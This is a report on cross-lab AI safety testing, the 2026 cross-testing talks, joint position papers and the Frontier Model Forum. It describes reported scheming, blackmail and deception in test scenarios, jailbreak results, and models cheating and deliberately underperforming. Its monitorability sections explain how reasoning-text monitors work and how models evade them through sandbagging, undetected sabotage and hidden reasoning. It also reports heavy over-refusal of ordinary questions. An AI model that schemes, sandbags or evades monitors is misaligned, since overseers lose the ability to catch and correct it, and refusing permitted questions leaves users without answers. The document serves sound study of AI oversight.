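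The difference between system and developer messages in the tutoring test nearly disappeared in a later model. OpenAI reported scores of 0.96 and 0.97 for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model in its next generation. OpenAI now says the o3 and o4-mini system card describes a system no longer in production, so the scores from the exercise are mainly of historical interest.

### OpenAI's factual and scheming tests

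OpenAI turned off web browsing for its factual tests to see what the models did when they could not look up an answer. The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions overall, but the rate varied widely by subject. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of questions about music and 33% of those about history. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up far more answers.

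Claude's caution did not make its answers much more accurate. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. OpenAI wrote that with browsing on, current models did so well that this test became almost trivial. The 70% refusal figure is therefore useful evidence of how Claude handled uncertainty, but a poor guide to how often it would have refused a customer with web search.

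OpenAI's scheming tests used 13 scenarios in which a model worked through a multi-step task and had a reason to deceive someone. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, for 1,300 runs per model, and averaged the scheming rates across scenarios. An average can hide a severe problem, because a model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the others would average about 8%, the same as a model that schemed 8% of the time in all of them. To make such cases visible, OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, schemed in fewer than 5% of runs, or schemed in fewer than half.

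o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly, so reasoning did not reliably make a model more honest. OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies. That result is harder to interpret than it looks, because researchers had developed nearly all the scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. On scenarios designed without any particular model in mind, OpenAI's models might have come out ahead.

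Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite bias because its researchers designed them around Claude's known weaknesses. Such tests tend to be hardest for the models they were built for, and a rival's model may pass because nobody has looked for its weaknesses.

### Did the exercise expose blind spots?

Press coverage and both companies presented the exercise as a way to find problems a developer would miss on its own. A VentureBeat headline credited the tests with exposing jailbreak and misuse risks. OpenAI wanted to find gaps, and Anthropic hoped to discover blind spots in its methods. Yet both companies warned against exact comparisons of their models. heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* also concluded that the two reports did not allow exact comparisons, because each company had used its own procedures.

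The warnings matter more for comparisons between models than for claims about a single model. One genuine transcript is enough to show that GPT-4.1 will help plan an attack. To show that it is more dangerous than Claude Opus 4, testers have to treat the two models alike, so differences in tools, reasoning settings and instructions are a problem. Both companies still ranked the models, though only in broad terms.

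The finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are easier to misuse than o3 holds up fairly well. Anthropic found this in long conversations using its auditing agent, and OpenAI found the same weakness using jailbreaks that were often a single prompt, so a flaw in one company's tools would not explain both results.

The evidence for ranking o3 above the Claude models is much weaker. o3 did better than Opus 4 in Anthropic's long conversations, but Anthropic's second agent found no advantage for o3 over either Claude model. In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3, mostly because of grading errors. On the tutoring test, Sonnet 4 performed about as well as o3 when both had only a system message.

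The developer may also have already known about a real weakness that the exercise found, in which case it was not a blind spot. OpenAI had previously reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Before the exercise began, Anthropic had published findings on Claude's tendency to blackmail and to report wrongdoing. Neither company listed the findings that were new to it. Claude's frequent refusals may have been new to Anthropic, since OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to them, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

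The better-documented flaws were in the tests. Anthropic's tool errors were one example, and OpenAI found another in its main jailbreak test. That test put each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises, making roughly 1,200 prompts, and used an automated grader to judge the answers. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of apparent failures, they found that the grader had often penalised safe answers, particularly Claude's.

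In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against families and disabled people from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 told him to judge applicants by credit, income and rental history, as the law requires, and the grader marked this answer as a failure. The grader also misjudged OpenAI's models, but less often, so OpenAI would have had fewer chances to notice the problem if it had tested only its own models.

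## The cross-testing contract reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September 2026. The Information's source was one person with direct knowledge of the talks, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The companies' lawyers worked on finalising the agreement in early 2026, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* from the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Both companies declined to comment.

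Like the 2025 exercise, this agreement would have given neither company an early look at its rival's next release. It also would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. AzerNEWS, SBS and Rai mention no terms on publication, so the companies may have planned to keep the results private.

### Conflicting accounts of the talks

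Among the outlets that relayed the story, Mint and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* both described the talks as ongoing, and Rai added that details might change as they continued. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through. He was quoting a summary on the podcast The AI Daily Brief that the companies had abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

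Reports that describe the talks as ongoing are probably mistaken. The Information used the past tense in its headline and placed the talks before OpenAI's security incidents. A brief item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, suggests how the confusion arose. Its headline describes the talks as current, but its text places them earlier in the year.

It is harder to tell whether the companies abandoned the deal. The only report that they did is Ehsan's third-hand account. According to SBS, the person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before the hacking incidents. They may have signed it, shelved it or let it lapse.

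No source establishes why the deal lapsed, if it did. The July incidents are an obvious possible cause, because OpenAI began a full review of its safety strategy after them, but AzerNEWS and SBS report only the order of events. A general breakdown in relations seems unlikely. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also discussed founding a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

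### Why a rival needs permission to test

Anyone can pay for access to Claude or OpenAI's models, but both companies restrict what a competitor may do with it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The full clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also bans reverse engineering. It includes an exception, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", but as worded this might apply only to reselling the service.

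OpenAI's services agreement similarly bars customers from using "Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services" unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. It also bars them from reverse engineering the services or extracting data in ways the services do not allow.

Neither clause mentions safety testing. A lab that only counted how often a rival's model helped with crimes would arguably comply with both. Problems arise when the lab uses what it has learned. If OpenAI's researchers noticed that Claude handles questions about self-harm well and trained the next GPT model to match, they would be using Claude to improve a competing product, even though their purpose was safety. The companies can avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance what each may do with the results.

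Misuse tests also need permission because OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to use its services in ways that violate its policies. To find out whether a model will help build a bomb, a tester has to ask it to help. Without an exemption, the tester could lose its account for running the test.

Both companies also have a commercial reason to control testing, because a tester could train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Ehsan calls this the "quiet obstacle" to cross-testing. Anthropic's roughly 1,250 pooled conversations per model in 2025 were probably far too few to copy a model's general abilities, and a competitor willing to break the rules could collect much more through ordinary paid accounts. Tests might still help a competitor copy something narrower, such as how a model works through long tasks, especially if the competitor also receives the model's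 reasoning text.

A tester's prompts are also at risk. Anthropic's standard terms bar it from training models on customers' content, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary of the version in force from June 2025. But such a ban alone would not stop a rival's staff from reading stored prompts and writing similar ones for their own use.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of access in 2025

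Under the same terms, Anthropic may suspend or end a customer's access without liability for the suspension. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reported that Anthropic revoked an OpenAI team's API access in summer 2025, shortly after the two companies had finished testing each other's models. The team was different from the one involved in the testing, and Anthropic alleged a breach of its ban on using Claude to improve competing products.

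OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff that the two events were unrelated. He expected competition to stay fierce even as the companies' safety teams tried to work together. In his reported comments, he did not say whether the other team had broken the terms.

Anthropic had said that safety evaluations could continue. Carlini, one of its testers, told Zeff that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and wanted such collaboration to happen more regularly. Neither statement bound Anthropic as a contract would.

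Anthropic would also have had to decide which of OpenAI's requests counted as safety evaluation. A product team may run the same tests as a safety team, and their requests look alike at the API. A contract could name the people, accounts and purposes that qualify, and require each company to keep access open until the tests end.

### What a no-retention clause protects and what it costs

When OpenAI tests Claude, each company receives the other's data. OpenAI sends prompts to Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could store them, and Claude's answers go back to OpenAI, which could store those too. OpenAI then grades the answers and writes up its findings. If neither company may keep the other's data, Anthropic has to delete the prompts and OpenAI has to delete the answers.

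| Data | Who deletes it | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts | Anthropic | OpenAI's tests stay private and usable | Anthropic cannot rerun the tests to find the cause of a fault |
| Claude's answers | OpenAI | OpenAI cannot train on them later | Nobody can recheck the grades or quote the answers |

The press accounts do not define "data". Mint and Rai refer to data obtained during testing, which would include the model's answers, while AzerNEWS refers only to "each other's data". If the companies meant only the tester's prompts, the clause would do little to restrict researchers, since outside evaluators who have such an arrangement with OpenAI can still study the answers they receive.

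If the clause also covers answers, grading errors become much harder to correct. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers discovered their grader's mistakes about Claude by reading the answers. If they had deleted the answers as soon as the grader finished, they would have had only the scores, which made Claude look less safe than it was. Anthropic could have objected but would have had no transcript to cite as evidence.

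The tester would still have its own prompts and could run them again, but a model's answers vary, so a rare fault may not reappear. If o4-mini's true rate of blackmail was the 1% that Anthropic measured in 2025, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no blackmail in 100 repeat tests. At o3's rate of 9%, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. Deletion therefore most damages evidence of rare behaviour, and some of the most serious faults may be rare. If the developer has since updated or withdrawn the model, a rerun cannot show whether the original version had the fault.

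Deleting the model's answers also limits what a tester can publish. Both companies relied heavily on excerpts in 2025, and Bowman and colleagues' "existence proofs" persuade only readers who can see what the model wrote. Without the answers, a tester could still publish rates and general descriptions, but readers would have to take them on trust.

A no-retention clause can weaken protection against distillation. Anthropic could normally check its logs for signs that OpenAI was collecting training data instead of running tests, but not if it has deleted the prompts. It also has no way to inspect OpenAI's storage. A binding contract would let Anthropic sue if OpenAI broke its promise, but Anthropic would first have to discover the breach.

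The companies could reduce these drawbacks by keeping transcripts until both had checked the findings, or by leaving them with an outsider both trusted. They could also exempt excerpts that both had cleared for publication. It is not known whether they discussed any of these options.

### Liability for ignoring a rival's warning

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both labs, called for a much broader scheme in mid-September 2026. He said that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies should let rivals test their models, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Companies would no longer be the only ones checking their own models, and competitors could raise the alarm if they found a problem. Musk wanted the tests to take place before release, but the other companies had not agreed to the plan,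 according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*.

Ehsan quotes Musk as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. If the model then harmed someone who sued, the developer would want to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. A dated warning from a rival about the same behaviour would undermine that defence, and the injured person's lawyers could demand to see it.

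Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing is unstable because labs that take part accumulate written warnings that other labs avoid, which gives each lab a reason to let others go first. He argues that a rule binding every lab would remove this disadvantage. He was writing for Microsoft's investors and offers no evidence that lawyers for OpenAI or Anthropic reasoned this way.

The argument also overstates how much would change. Developers already record known faults when they test their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly documented faults in each other's models in 2025. A rival's warning is harder to dismiss than an internal one, and the developer cannot quietly ignore it. Under the reported contract, however, the companies would have tested only models already on sale, so a warning would have come too late to stop a release. It would instead have counted against a company that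 kept selling the model without fixing it.

Supporters of cross-testing can reply that creating such a record is the point of the exercise. A warning does little good if the developer can ignore it without consequences. Musk was arguing for cross-testing, so he presumably saw liability as a reason for companies to act on what their rivals found. In July he had said that AI companies should police themselves and flag safety problems, with government intervening only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Under such a system, the threat of lawsuits would partly replace regulation. A lab that refuses testing to stay ignorant may improve its position in court without making its model any less dangerous.

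The reply is partly persuasive, but it assumes that rivals will write honest warnings. A lab could exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's product, or play one down in the hope of similar treatment. Ehsan also warns that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete and make no one much safer. A court would need to see the evidence behind a warning to judge whether the developer should have acted on it, but under a strict no-retention clause the tester would already have deleted the model's answers.

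## Position papers signed by staff of several labs

A position paper argues for a view or a research agenda and reports little or no new data. It doesn't require the model access, exemptions from terms or data agreement that a lab needs from a rival before testing its models. Staff of competing labs signed two prominent position papers, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In the first, they asked developers to protect their ability to monitor a model's reasoning text. In the second, they asked governments to prepare for AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research.

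### Who signed the 2025 paper on reasoning text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a model's reasoning text can reveal an intention to misbehave, and that developers could easily lose this means of oversight. More than half of the paper's 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
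| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 2 |
| Amazon, Meta and METR | 1 each |
| Six other organisations | 1 each |

Both lead authors worked outside the competing labs at the time, Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had one senior author on the paper. Rivals may find it easier to send comments to an outsider than to let a competitor control the draft, but the authors did not explain the arrangement.

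The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. They also included Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, whom Anthropic's team thanked for facilitating the cross-evaluation that same summer.

Four more people appear in a separate list of "expert endorsers": Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence also develop AI but had no staff among the authors, so the list extended the paper's support to two more competitors. The authors did not define what an endorser agrees to, but endorsers presumably support the general argument without answering for every sentence.

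The authors stated in a footnote that the paper gives their individual views and not necessarily those of their institutions. OpenAI was therefore not on record as agreeing with it, even though its chief scientist was. The companies may or may not have reviewed the text, since an employer can let its staff speak for themselves and still check the draft for secrets.

### Why reasoning text can be monitored, and what could end that

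Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which passes information up through a stack of layers. Information cannot flow back down to an earlier layer, so a model can perform only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row before it has to produce a word. To reason for longer, it must write down intermediate results and read them back in. Korbak and colleagues compared this written text to working memory. They argued that a model has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task is hard enough, and that people can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language.

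They thought many of the worst harms would require this kind of reasoning. To sabotage a project or secretly copy itself to another computer, a model would have to plan ahead. A monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning text and flags suspicious passages, would then have a chance to catch the plan. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. This can also help a monitor, but the developer cannot count on it continuing.

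Developers also mostly reward the final answer and not the reasoning, which keeps the reasoning informative. In published experiments, models that cheated often wrote things like "Let's hack" first.

Developers could lose this advantage in several ways. If they greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers, the text may drift away from readable English, because nothing in the training favours clarity. If they reward reasoning for being brief or inoffensive, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. A developer can also affect the reasoning without ever scoring it. If it uses a monitor to find loopholes that models exploit in training, and closes each one it finds, the remaining loopholes will be those that models exploit without mentioning them. Over several rounds, training may then favour models that cheat silently. A new architecture might also let a model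 reason at length internally, in numbers instead of words.

Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring a model's reasoning text only as an addition to other safety methods. The text can look harmless while the model does its harmful reasoning elsewhere, so a clean transcript is not strong evidence of safety.

### What the authors asked of developers

Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to create standard tests of monitorability, run them regularly and publish the results in their system cards, along with the methods and their limitations. Possible tests included having another model rate how clear the reasoning is, changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and measuring how often a monitor catches deliberate misbehaviour.

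Developers should then consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. If it released a model with a new architecture that was harder to monitor, it might explain that decision in the system card.

None of this binds any company. The paper also says developers might be justified in accepting a small loss of monitorability if training the reasoning directly made models much safer, which it calls plausible, "though far from clear".

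The signatories took no position on whether developers should show reasoning text to customers. Customers who read it could report problems, but developers would then face legal and reputational pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which is a sound reason for caution. The question is also commercially sensitive because competitors could train their own models on the text (distillation), and staff of rival companies might have struggled to agree on a recommendation.

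### Why published results are easier to clear

The paper cites published studies as evidence and contains no new experiments or unpublished data from the labs. Its authors had written many of those studies themselves. Five of OpenAI's six signatories had co-written a study of monitoring earlier in 2025. Four of Anthropic's five had co-written *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and three of Google DeepMind's had worked on a study of whether models can evade monitors.

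An argument built on such results should be easier to clear than a joint experiment, though this is an inference, since Korbak and colleagues do not discuss clearance. Each company had presumably reviewed its own staff's studies before they were published, so its reviewers would not have had to approve the findings again. The paper has no long transcripts that a competitor could use for distillation and no scores showing one company's models to be worse than another's. Reviewers would mainly have needed to check the recommendations and look for hints of unpublished plans.

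Agreement among so many people is still difficult. The 41 authors came from about 15 organisations. If each organisation could veto any sentence and independently accepted 95% of them, only about 46% of the sentences would remain (0.95¹⁵). Many organisations may not have had or wanted a veto, but any author could have refused to sign, which has a similar effect. When everyone has to approve a draft, the claims that remain tend to be ones nobody objects to.

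The paper does not describe the labs' own practices. It warns against putting pressure on reasoning text but does not disclose which companies were already doing so. It cites public research on architectures that reason internally, without saying whether any author's employer planned to use one. Pachocki and Legg were probably in a position to know.

### OpenAI's later disclosures about monitorability

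OpenAI went on to do much of what the paper asked. It published a study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, and released its tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) addressed the same request with measures that are easier to run. They score legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. The researchers published a prompt that has any capable model do the scoring. Anyone can use the prompt, but only on reasoning text they can see. If a developer hides a model's reasoning, it has to run the test itself or give someone else access.

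In the most informative disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the drop in monitorability was "substantial" and appeared at most output lengths.

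OpenAI gave several reasons to interpret these results cautiously. The results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion might largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

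This conclusion fits the 2025 argument well. If a model has to write down its reasoning only on hard tasks, evasion should be easiest on simple ones. The improvement in flags is harder to interpret, because if OpenAI's monitors relied partly on reasoning text, a model that discloses less would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI does not explain in its summary how much of the improvement this could account for.

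Korbak and colleagues also warned that a model might hide its reasoning once it knew someone was monitoring it, and another result from the system card supports this. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately in one test. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but did not say how it would define the limit.

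The cause of the decline is disputed. Two days before the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with a technique that can obscure a model's reasoning. Gizmodo identified it as recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before writing anything. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had cited research on recurrent depth as an example of what could end monitoring. Pachocki called the report "confused" but gave no specifics and did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique.

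Korbak, by then an OpenAI employee, attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. He could draw on inside knowledge, but he was also discussing his employer's flagship product. Still, he wrote that he was "deeply worried" and that monitoring had "no good substitute now". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had also signed the 2025 paper, wrote that the reported technique might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had just led Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he thought the investigation would have gone much worse without the agents' reasoning text.

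The paper probably only partly explains OpenAI's openness. OpenAI's staff had published on monitoring before they signed it, so the company might have reported the decline anyway. OpenAI's summary also compares Astra only with the company's own earlier model, so readers cannot tell whether Claude or Google's Gemini is easier to monitor.

### The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning about AI systems that do AI research. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI accelerating its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Better systems would do more of the research, which would produce still better systems.

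The authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Anton Korinek, who lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. Most of the others work at universities or policy institutes. Pachocki and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed both this paper and the 2025 one. Hinton endorsed the 2025 paper and signed this one as an author.

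According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), the authors wrote in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) confirms this for Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz. A University of Cambridge programme published the paper, so no company's name is on it as a whole.

A byline can also omit an author's connection to a lab. The title page lists nobody from Meta. Dawn Song appears only as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research.

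Companies can officially back a statement that their employees have signed. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts posted messages in support. Such a post commits a company to little, but it does express the company's position.

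### Evidence the labs had already released

Chan and colleagues relied on company reports, published studies and their own calculations. Anthropic had reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It had also reported that the share of research work its systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. For OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, they quoted METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, in which each company could redact facts about itself. So the companies had already decided to release the figures and statements about their own operations.

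Reusing public figures makes a paper easier to approve but does not make the figures more reliable. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's 26%, and Clark's signature adds no detail about how the company measured it.

The central calculation depends on r, the returns to research effort. As a field advances, new discoveries usually take more work. Once AI does all the research, however, each advance also enlarges the research workforce. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. The paper cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five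 weeks.

Those conditions may not hold. The estimates rest on limited historical data, and computing power could become the bottleneck. Based on that data, a software-driven explosion would be impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grew in proportion to the largest training runs. The authors did not know whether it does, and wrote that they needed more data.

AI companies hold much of the data that would reduce this uncertainty. To estimate r better, researchers need to know how a company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Pachocki and Clark presumably had access to at least some of these figures at their own companies, but they may not have had permission to use them, or may not have wanted to ask. The paper leaves the figures out and instead proposes that governments consider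 requiring companies to report such information. Some of the signatories' employers could help fill this gap, the most important in the paper, without waiting for a law.

### How firmly the 2026 paper commits its signatories

Chan and colleagues said policymakers should "urgently" find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion and prepare society for its effects. They asked policymakers only to "consider" most of their specific proposals, which include placing independent auditors inside companies, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period and creating ways to pause particular research workloads. They also warned that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

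The 2026 paper addresses all these requests to governments, so Pachocki and Clark could sign it without implying that OpenAI or Anthropic would act before a government required it. The 2025 paper had asked developers to change their own conduct, so readers could later compare its requests with what OpenAI did.

Summaries by others dropped some of the paper's hedging. On its web page, GovAI, the research institute where lead author Alan Chan works, described the limits on capabilities as "a speed limit on capabilities growth" and listed them among several examples of what policymakers "should urgently prioritize" (GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*). Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, although he noted later in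 the article that the authors considered one far from certain. The paper concludes only that automation "might soon trigger one". The public may attribute a bolder claim to lab staff who agreed to careful wording.

### Consensus wording and the weight of rival signatures

Critics can object that a paper many rivals will sign is unlikely to require much of any of them. The 2025 paper set no minimum level of monitorability, so OpenAI could release a less monitorable model without clearly going against it. If the signatories had asked developers not to release such a model unless outside evaluators agreed, anyone could have checked whether OpenAI complied. The vague wording also hid disagreement. Greenblatt and Pachocki both signed the paper, but when the report about Astra's architecture appeared, Greenblatt was alarmed and Pachocki dismissed the report as confused.

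Cautious wording in a jointly signed paper can reflect real doubt as well as bargaining. In 2025, nobody knew how much monitorability was enough, and "Chain of Thought Monitorability" listed that as an open question. A single careful researcher might have hedged in the same places. Without earlier drafts, readers cannot tell which hedges express real doubt and which were added to get someone to sign.

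One argument for such papers is that rivals' signatures make a warning harder to dismiss as self-interested. If OpenAI alone had urged developers not to train reasoning text to look safe, competitors could have suspected it of promoting its own methods. That suspicion is much less plausible when staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree. The signatories also warned against techniques that could give their own employers an advantage, which makes their concern more credible.

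Agreement between rivals is less persuasive when their interests coincide. OpenAI and Anthropic both gain if investors believe that their systems will soon do the work of millions of researchers, and both might cope with new reporting rules more easily than a small competitor. The 2026 paper was also signed by academics, many of whom have no evident stake in either company, which partly reduces this concern. But they relied on the companies' own figures for much of their evidence on how quickly automation is advancing.

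Signing a paper also gives critics a statement to quote against the signatory. When OpenAI released Astra, Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had co-signed a paper describing reasoning text as valuable but fragile. The release went ahead, and a reminder in the press does little harm to a company of OpenAI's size.

The objection is right about the papers as commitments, because neither gives the public a way to hold a company to anything specific. It is much weaker when the papers are treated as evidence of what senior researchers believe. Pachocki's signature shows that OpenAI's chief scientist considered the loss of readable reasoning a serious risk more than a year before his company reported a substantial decline. A statement from Anthropic alone could not have shown that.

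## The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

The lab employees who signed the two position papers gave their individual views. Companies can publish together without naming any employee or firm through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members do not include Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) or any Chinese developer.

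Members also exchange unpublished safety information through the Forum. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other or agree to do, so company lawyers have to consider it before approving joint work.

### How the Forum attributes its reports

Many of the Frontier Model Forum's publications are issue briefs on topics such as how to test a model for biological risks. On a list of publications from early 2025, the Forum named itself as the author of every item. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), meetings with biosafety experts on threats, tests, risk thresholds and safeguards helped inform three of the briefs. These details do not establish who wrote the drafts or whether a single member could have a passage removed.

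One of the three, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), gives an idea of how much detail remains when several firms have to agree. The Forum proposed three tiers for sharing information from biological safety tests, and tried to balance the benefits of openness against the risk of helping someone do harm or drawing attention to a dangerous possibility. In its annual report, the Forum described the scheme as "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms".

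That description attributes the scheme to all the members but does not bind any of them to it. It does not show whether any firm follows the tiers, or whether Anthropic, for example, wanted to disclose more than Meta. Another brief, from December 2024, sorted biological safety tests by method and subject. Firms can agree on such categories without disclosing how any model scored, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic's parallel reports gave results for named models. Shared terms may still help outsiders compare the companies' own reports.

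### What members share in confidence

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws such as jailbreaks and tampered training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be responsible.
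- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. The Forum worked with the firms' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope and the legal protections.

The announcement links only two examples to particular companies: OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. Both companies had already published that material, and the Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms.

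The Forum was vaguer about unpublished material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not name the firms, give the number of items or describe any flaw that a member had fixed as a result. The Forum also reported that its procedures kept the exchanges confidential, protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with competition law, but outsiders cannot verify this.

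Neither document explains when a member may publish research based on information it has received through the Forum. If a Google researcher learned of a flaw in Claude this way, Google would presumably need Anthropic's consent to write about it. Private sharing can therefore replace publication. That is reasonable for a working jailbreak but harder to justify for a dangerous capability in a model already on sale, because customers and governments have good reason to know about it.

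Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were sharing information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Preventing copying may improve safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the firms' revenue.

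Later that month, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to lead in AI without companies breaking the rules on information-sharing and collaboration. He declined to comment specifically on the distillation work, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

### Why the law treats some exchanges as suspect

Competition depends partly on companies not knowing what their rivals will do. If Lab A does not know when Lab B will launch its next model, A has a reason to launch soon and keep its prices low. If B reveals that it will wait until spring, A can wait too, and customers get a new model later. For this reason, US authorities are wary of rivals discussing future plans, even when neither has promised anything.

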